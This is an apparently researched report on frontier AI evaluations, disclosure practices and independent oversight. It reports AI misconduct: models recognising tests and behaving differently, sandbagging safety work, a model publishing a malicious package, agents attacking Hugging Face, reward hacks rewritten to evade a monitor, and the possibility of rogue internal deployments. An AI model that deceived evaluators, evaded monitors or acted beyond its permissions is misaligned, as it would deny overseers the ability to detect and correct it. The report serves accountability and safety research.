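A good score has little value if a misaligned model would probably have got the same one, as the objection says. But the objection doesn't show that a misaligned model would have done so, and no developer has measured that probability for a current model. The closest evidence comes from exercises with deliberately misaligned models, but few of those models had extensive training in hiding their faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which had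 missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might be weakening the results and similar behaviour might remain undetected. If an assessment misses minor faults that the model isn't hiding, one shouldn't assume that it would catch a skilled deceiver 80% of the time.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Anthropic's main reply is that it also watches its models in real use, and it describes data from monitored pilot use as inherently immune to evaluation awareness. This is too strong, because the Codex models suspected an evaluation in up to 23.5% of real cases. Real use does reveal faults that tests miss. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behaviour OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. Because few people were using the model and OpenAI was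 monitoring them, it could pause access, write new evaluations and strengthen the safeguards.

That model wasn't trying to go undetected for months, but Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle judge discovery too risky and do nothing noticeable until long after release. It considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview is considerably more capable. According to Kumari, Anthropic adds in its August risk report that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken Anthropic's confidence that they can't exploit gaps in that monitoring.

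Gaps in monitoring in 2026 let some of the attacks during cybersecurity tests go unnoticed for months. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty caused by such incidents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Developers can also make tests more realistic. Some of Anthropic's audit sessions with real tools now include copies of the company's own code. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from AISI's improved harness less test-like than those from the standard Petri tool 74% of the time. But developers have to keep improving realism. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replays of real conversations can fail if the simulated tool results are inconsistent.

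OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as one source of evidence alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. Kumari reports that Anthropic similarly plans to keep some arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests.

Even a perfectly realistic test doesn't guarantee that testers will see a model's real-world behaviour, because the model may still believe it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 published its malicious package in a completely real environment. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives quotes the company as admitting that the model recognised what publishing it would mean if the environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". More realistic tests can also endanger outsiders, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access.

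Researchers can use interpretability to test a model without it being aware of the test. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and repeated a range of alignment tests. In the automated audits, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The change would probably have been much larger if the model had been hiding general hostility whenever it recognised a test.

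For Mythos Preview, this is probably the best direct evidence against the objection, but it depends on Anthropic having found the right patterns to suppress. Anthropic has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. It also did not use suppression in its most realistic sessions, which used real tools.

Suppression can also make the model less capable overall, which might increase misbehaviour through confusion or reduce it through poor planning. Participants in a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* disagree about how serious this is. One notes that Anthropic suppressed random patterns as a control, and expects that future controls could match the loss of performance. Another objects that an experiment being possible does not mean it has been done, and that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment evaluations with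 awareness suppressed.

Lastly, a deceptive model has to hide its plans. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's chain of thought fully accounts for its reasoning. But it argues that if a plan needs many steps of reasoning and none appear in the text, the model has to do them all within a single pass through its network, the computation that produces one token. That limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be. Anthropic also argues that its earlier models were too poor at keeping secrets to hide a consistent bad aim through months of heavy use. No such aim came to light, so it concludes that similar training probably doesn't produce one. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than before.

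The argument is weaker against simple deception. Anthropic acknowledges that doing slightly worse on safety research may take very little reasoning. Part of the evidence is also circular, because it comes from tests of secrecy, and a deceptive model would have a motive to do badly on those. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview did so, because scores on the secret side tasks rose from one model to the next at a plausible rate, and the model would have had to fake a result that fitted the trend. However, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two other tests, including the password test, which surprised Anthropic.

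Apollo, an outside research group, will soon examine a similar argument at OpenAI under an agreement of November 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo will assess, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. If Apollo confirms that claim, the objection will be much weaker for the models it examined. More capable models would need a new assessment.

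## What developers publish about their evaluations

Outsiders can't rerun most of the tests developers rely on, so they have to judge claims about a model from its developer's system cards and risk reports. These documents differ widely in how much detail they include, and even a long one may omit information a reader needs to check its conclusion.

### Results, methods, reasoning and errors

A developer can disclose a result, the method behind it, the reasoning that leads from it to a conclusion, and any errors. The invented developer published only its conclusion and the result, a 29% success rate in its model's attempts to break into simulated networks. It left out the method, including the 40 networks, the five attempts at each, the harness and the token budget. It also didn't explain why its staff compared their threshold with 29% rather than with the 58% they got by counting differently,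 or disclose errors such as the two networks where a server never started.

Real system cards often give more than this, but unevenly. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update quotes a passage from the Claude Mythos Preview system card about suppressing the model's internal sense of being tested. The passage reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" and limited effects on other behaviour.

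The passage gives the result without numbers, so "modest" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 15%. It outlines the method but omits how strongly the researchers suppressed the patterns and how many runs they made, so readers can't check the result. It also reports no errors and gives no conclusion about the model's overall safety. Anthropic gives its reasoning in the risk update instead, where it argues that this experiment and its monitoring of real use together make it unlikely that test awareness undermined the assessment.

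The risk update describes another test much more fully. Anthropic wanted to know whether any of its training environments might teach a model to seek power, so it had an early version of Mythos Preview score each environment out of 100. None scored above 18, and staff reviewed all those above 5. The scoring repeatedly failed for 0.3% of environments, which staff checked by hand. An appendix prints most of the prompt. An outsider can therefore object that the question in the prompt is the wrong one, or that a model shouldn't grade the environments used to train it.

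### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks but not uplift trials or red teaming, in which people try to get a model to produce harmful output. It has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

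| Part of the standard | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat the test concerns; which results would rule the danger in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the developer wrote and checked the marking criteria |
| Human markers, if any | Who they were; how they marked; how often they agreed |
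| Automated marker, if any | Which model it was; how it marked; whether anyone compared it with people or other automated markers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active in the test and any adjustment for them; the techniques for getting the best performance |
| Performance | Typical or maximum scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Human comparison, if any | Who took part and how the testers recruited them; their scores and how their test differed from the model's; how the testers got their best performance |
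| No human comparison | Why one would be unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; which results would have refuted it, and whether the developer said so in advance; expected performance in the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Readers need to know how many questions a test has to work out the margin of error on its score. If a model answers about half of 33 questions correctly, for example, the usual 95% margin is about 17 percentage points either way. Readers also need to know how long staff had to interpret the results to judge whether they could have acted on a bad one, since a developer that gets its scores the evening before a launch is unlikely to cancel it.

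STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a complete description of a badly designed test could get full marks. A high grade means readers have the information they need to find the test's flaws. If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report, so that readers have to trust the independent body instead of the developer.

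### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test, ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly met by at least one developer for at least one test, and eight were fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably just by copying each other's best reporting practices.

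No developer met the remaining seven items. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have refuted its conclusion. The last omission is hard to excuse, because a developer could state such results without revealing anything about weapons.

Applying STREAM takes judgement, and all three reviewers had helped write it. Two of them graded most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited the developers to object before finalising the grades. The totals also give every item the same weight, although a missing refutation condition matters more than a missing question count. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the low scores don't show that developers had rejected it.

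The omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have thought the newer model was no better at virology. The easier test may have stopped distinguishing between the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it, but a warning about the easier format would still have helped.

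Reed and colleagues also added the missing scores from human experts to Google DeepMind's six results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, the results look much less reassuring with the human scores than in Google DeepMind's chart, which shows only gradual improvement from one Gemini model to the next.

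Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. The report says the questions cover specific steps towards a weapon, but not whether a model has to recall facts or plan and reason to answer them. A single example with the dangerous details blacked out would have made the score much easier to interpret.

### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less detail. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and had seven experts grade it. These are the grades most relevant to evaluations and disclosure:

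| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | D- | F |

The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one sentence of its text. The C is consistent with OpenAI's score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

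A company can get a good grade for information sharing without reporting its evaluations well. The ten indicators in that category include publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), signing voluntary codes, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. How openly a company describes its elicitation methods counts towards a separate category, risk assessment, as do the tests themselves. Anthropic's B+ is therefore compatible with the gaps that Reed and colleagues found.

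The reviewers found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship models in the index and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. They described "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on automated AI research. Meta had done more testing than before but left out manipulation.

The Chinese developers' low grades partly reflect how little they publish. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found no disclosed evaluations of biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated research or scheming for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those models are now old, and by summer 2026 reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing signs of misalignment. Z.ai had also answered the institute's survey, which xAI had not. The institute explained Chinese regulation to its reviewers because companies in China face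 binding rules and may have less reason to publish voluntary safety documents.

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency and has to assume official reports are truthful. Even judging whether a report contains a particular comparison can be difficult. The winter edition credits Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with human and expert comparisons in biology, while Reed and colleagues found none for the benchmark scores. The two reviews may have used different versions of the report or counted different things as a comparison. Grades like these are useful for finding large gaps between companies, but a reader who needs to know about one test has to read the developer's own document.

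### Late reports and models in internal use

A report published after a model's release can't help customers or governments decide what to do beforehand. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and a sparse model card in April. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded is dated June 27, so people could use the model for about three months before that report was available.

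Even a report published on release day may be late, because developers usually use models internally first. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since the other companies may have done the same without saying so.

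Internal use matters because staff may give a new model access to code, computing power and research that customers don't have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report the capabilities of models used internally, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place, and who governs their use. Developers could publish this information in system cards or share it privately with regulators.

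Anthropic's April update reports that staff used Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent for research, training and security work, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, but it had no permission to manage access controls. The section on usage relies on words like "widely" and "extensively". Figures for how much work the model did without review would let outsiders judge whether its access was growing faster than the company's ability to monitor the model.

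### Redactions in Anthropic's April 2026 update

Anthropic redacts its risk update to remove text that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosing it. The company lets its technical staff, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, read the full version, and has promised to show it to some outside reviewers. It asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

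Notes in the public version mark where text is missing and why. In the sections on earlier models, training and hidden reasoning, the reason given is always intellectual property. One of these notes follows Anthropic's claim that experience with earlier models still provides some evidence about Mythos Preview, despite the large jump in capability. Readers can't tell whether the missing text contains the main support for that claim or a minor technical detail. Marking the gap is much better than hiding it, but the notes would be more useful if they described the kind of information removed.

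### What changed between April 7 and April 10

Anthropic published the update on April 7 and issued a revised version three days later, with a list of changes at the front.

| Subject | April 7 | April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the monitoring of training | Staff tested the monitoring on a "diverse" set of reward hacks | Staff tested "a key component" of it on a set of reward hacks |
| Future risk | Anthropic has an achievable path to keeping risks low | There is an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of failure found in Mythos Preview |
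| Obstacles to keeping risk low | No fundamental barriers | No fundamental barriers at current and near-future levels of capability |
| Tests of secret-keeping | Even one named test is an imperfect stand-in for the dangerous tasks | The tests in general are imperfect stand-ins |
| Overall risk from misalignment | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | The same |

The first change corrects a claim about evidence. Anthropic uses automated monitoring to find bad behaviour during training, and had tested the monitoring by feeding it known examples. The monitoring flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to count them as a severe problem. It missed some in which the model did only the part of a task that would be graded, and one in which the grader accepted a confident wrong answer.

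Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the detected examples to make them harder to catch. With one attempt, the model couldn't get any of them below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it did so for about 40% of them. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against this monitoring.

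On April 7, readers would have taken all these figures as results for the whole monitoring system. Testing one component can understate or overstate the system's performance, depending on how the parts fit together. Suppose the component catches 90% of the reward hacks it receives. If a separate monitor catches half of the ones the component misses, the whole system catches 95%. But if an earlier filter passes only 70% of reward hacks to the component, the system catches 63%. The revised section doesn't explain which arrangement is closer to the actual system.

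After the correction, Anthropic kept its conclusion that the monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect)" visibility into reward hacks. This could still be right, especially if the tested component provides most of that visibility, but the test now supports it less directly. Anthropic should have explained why evidence about one component was enough for a conclusion about the monitoring as a whole. The overall risk rating also rests on other evidence, so the correction alone is not a reason to reject it.

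The list of changes describes the monitoring correction clearly but is less informative about future risk. It explains that the revised passages concern failures like those in Mythos Preview and not all future alignment risks. It doesn't mention that a path to keeping risks low has become a path to "significant improvement", or the new restriction to current and near-future capabilities. Readers have to compare the two versions to see how much more cautious Anthropic's forecast has become.

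Openly correcting the document within three days, with a dated list of corrections, is still good practice. The list would be better if it quoted the old wording beside the new and explained how each mistake happened. The cover still says April 7, so a citation with that date could refer to either version.

In the update, Anthropic also reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, including the one that exposed chains of thought to reward code, and admits that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. But in a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment", it says only that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a future model, without naming any. Reed and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in the 2025 reports.

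### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. A long delay like Google's in 2025 could now break the law. However, SB 53 exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might argue that this exemption covers an experimental release.

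New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois' SB 315 as another state law in force or due to take effect.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can voluntarily sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

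| Law or code | Public | Authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report for each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety protocols | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents |

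Regulators therefore learn much more than the public about models in internal use. California exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public-records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual reports on incidents. A private report can contain details that would be dangerous to publish. It helps only if the officials who receive it have the time and expertise to question it, and outsiders can't easily judge whether they do.

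SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition gives developers a legal reason to correct mistakes such as the one in Anthropic's first version, though it doesn't require a public list of changes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. From August 2, 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

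None of these laws requires companies to publish everything in STREAM. A company could comply with California's law by publishing an honest summary of its results that omits the number of questions, an example question, and what result would have changed its conclusion.

### Reasons for withholding

The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A biology test may contain steps towards a weapon, and a full account of elicitation could teach an attacker how to get the most from a model. That risk justifies withholding particular questions and techniques, but not the number of runs, the experts' scores or the cut-off. A developer can also share the dangerous details with an independent reviewer, as STREAM recommends.

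Developers also worry that publishing a test will contaminate it, because future models may learn the answers in training. This is a good reason to keep most questions private. A developer could still publish one example and retire it from the test with little loss. Since secrecy also hides mistakes, as it did with FrontierMath, a developer with a private test should have someone outside the company check it.

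Redactions made to protect trade secrets are harder for outsiders to assess. Details of training environments or research methods could help competitors move faster, which might increase the risk. However, the company decides what counts as commercially sensitive, and it benefits when a redaction hides a weak argument. Laws that require the same disclosures from every developer reduce the disadvantage of being open, though a company with better methods still has more to lose by disclosing them.

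SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and information whose release could threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Having to justify redactions should discourage the vaguest ones, and keeping that text preserves evidence that investigators may need if something goes wrong.

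Publishing corrections also gives critics something to quote, and a developer that never looks for mistakes can present a cleaner record. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. If customers and regulators hold every admitted error against a company, they will encourage developers to hide worrying results too. When a developer has published no corrections, they should ask how it checks its results before taking that as a good sign.

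## What independent evaluators may see and say

Readers of a developer's own report have to trust the developer's choice of tests and account of the results. An outside evaluator can check both, but only if the developer grants access, and developers usually attach conditions. Readers need to know those conditions to decide how far to rely on an assessment described as independent.

### Five tests of independence

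An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who chooses the questions? A developer that sets them can steer the evaluator away from its weakest point.
- Who grants access? An evaluator who sees only selected records can't tell whether the rest look the same.
- Who pays? An evaluator that relies on a developer's money has a reason to keep the developer happy.
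- Who can redact? Removing the evidence for a conclusion can make a well-supported criticism look like an opinion.
- Who can stop publication? A veto affects what readers can learn even from the reports that do appear.

Suppose outsiders carry out 20 assessments and find a serious problem in five of them. If developers block four of those five reports, the public sees 16 reports, only one of which describes a serious problem. The rate of serious problems appears to be 6% instead of 25%, although every published report is accurate. Readers could allow for this if they knew that 20 assessments had begun, so announcing each assessment at the start is useful even if the developer can still block the report.

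METR did much of the outside evaluation work in 2026, some of it with Redwood Research. In November, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, announced pilots with OpenAI. In every case, the developer controlled the evaluators' access.

| Arrangement | Questions | Access | Redaction | Stopping publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Set by METR | Internal models and private information from each company | Each company, for its own private information | No veto, but a company could withdraw silently |
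| METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's own tests and OpenAI's results | The model and some private results | OpenAI checked for confidential material | OpenAI could block conclusions based on private information |
| Hugging Face investigation | A list agreed with OpenAI | Transcripts, but not the main model | OpenAI | No separate veto reported |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | One agreed system | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own | Only a broad summary could appear |
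| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Agreed models, periods and staff | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected material, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | OpenAI may request it | No results on internal-only models |

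Payment is harder to compare because an evaluator can refuse a fee and still be unable to do the work without the developer's resources. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will take money from OpenAI, but that OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens during the Hugging Face investigation, at OpenAI's expense.

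### METR's report on four developers

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, which AISI had lacked for GPT-5. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their capabilities were improving.

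METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. This conclusion depends on what access a company gives its agents and how closely it watches them, so a test of one public model could not have supported it.

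METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which parts of its private information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. The published conclusion was unwelcome to all four companies, which is some evidence that it mattered that they had no veto.

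The agreements still gave the companies considerable protection. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its private information. The report names four participants, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and withdrawn before then. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that no other redactions were important to its conclusions, but also that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims.

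METR says its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how often to challenge a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary care. Avoiding comparisons deprives readers of more, because a government or customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. If readers can't tell, that company faces no more pressure than the others. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

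In June 2026, METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol under weaker terms, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. It says it changed no conclusion because of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator who knows a developer can block its conclusions may write more cautiously from the start, even if the developer never does so, and readers would not see this in the report.

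### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows how limited time and access can weaken an assessment even if the evaluators write freely. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that they could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

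Transcripts can show what an agent did and what reasons it gave. But the investigators didn't have access to the model, so they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether the agent would have acted differently, as Anthropic later did by resampling its own models. This made the attack harder for them to explain than to describe.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's account of the investigation. If the three investigators had each read one a minute for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have read about 8,600, or 12%. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

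The analysis relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an analysis agent failed to say clearly that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific evidence that this was intentional, but a model that shares the faults of the agents it is analysing is a poor choice if an alternative exists. More time on site would have let people check more of the original material.

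OpenAI agreed to provide more data when the investigators found gaps in what they had received. The return visits improved the report, but they were at OpenAI's invitation. Investigators with a prior right to follow up would not have needed an invitation.

### Reviews of monitoring systems

A developer's monitoring is hard to assess from outside because it depends on internal software that changes often. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An Anthropic employee initiated the assessment, and METR published its findings with some redactions.

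METR and Redwood then each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. Reviewers found previously unknown weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

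OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22 that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two documents is security-sensitive and how much is merely embarrassing. As with biology tests, security justifies withholding methods an attacker could use, but not the number of serious faults or how much of the system the reviewers examined.

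OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. Readers have outside evidence of the vulnerabilities but only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. The review covered the system as it existed on or before July 21, while OpenAI was expanding it, and the findings were already three months old when they were published. In a short second visit, the reviewers could have tested the patches and the newer parts of the system.

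### From employee-like access to the November pilots

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea, a much weaker commitment than opening their own companies to evaluators.

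Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want such access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which outsiders cannot test by sending questions to a finished model. The agents' attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no final test could have prevented it.

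On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability research company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scoping the work, resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results, among other things. Access differs considerably among the four organizations.

Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training runs, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, threatens security or exposes intellectual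 property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could be unfavourable.

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has logs that prove this, it can publish the finding. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm what the engineer said, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's statement.

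According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over facts that employees know but nobody has written down. An employee worried about management's conduct may decide not to contact the assessors.

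Transluce's six-week pilot, due to begin in early December, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will see selected evaluations, many transcripts, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

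Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results about internal-only models, even though an important reason for working inside a developer is to examine models that outsiders can't reach. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers.

Under its terms, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This practice would be worth copying elsewhere. If OpenAI refuses access to the transcripts most likely to reveal a problem, readers will at least know about the refusal.

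METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but according to its announcement, which Zvi quotes, METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another review of OpenAI's monitoring.

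Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and the description of the work supports his view. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much of a check on the company.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Formal documents show what a company has decided to record, but an evaluator reading everyday messages might learn that staff had ignored an alert or doubted a test. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen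 the arrangements.

Zvi credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but concludes that it has not met Altman's commitment. The terms support his conclusion, because assessors needed permission for each conversation with OpenAI staff, which few employees do. Transluce also rejects outright the description of its access as employee-like. The pilots are still a considerable advance on testing a finished model from outside, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

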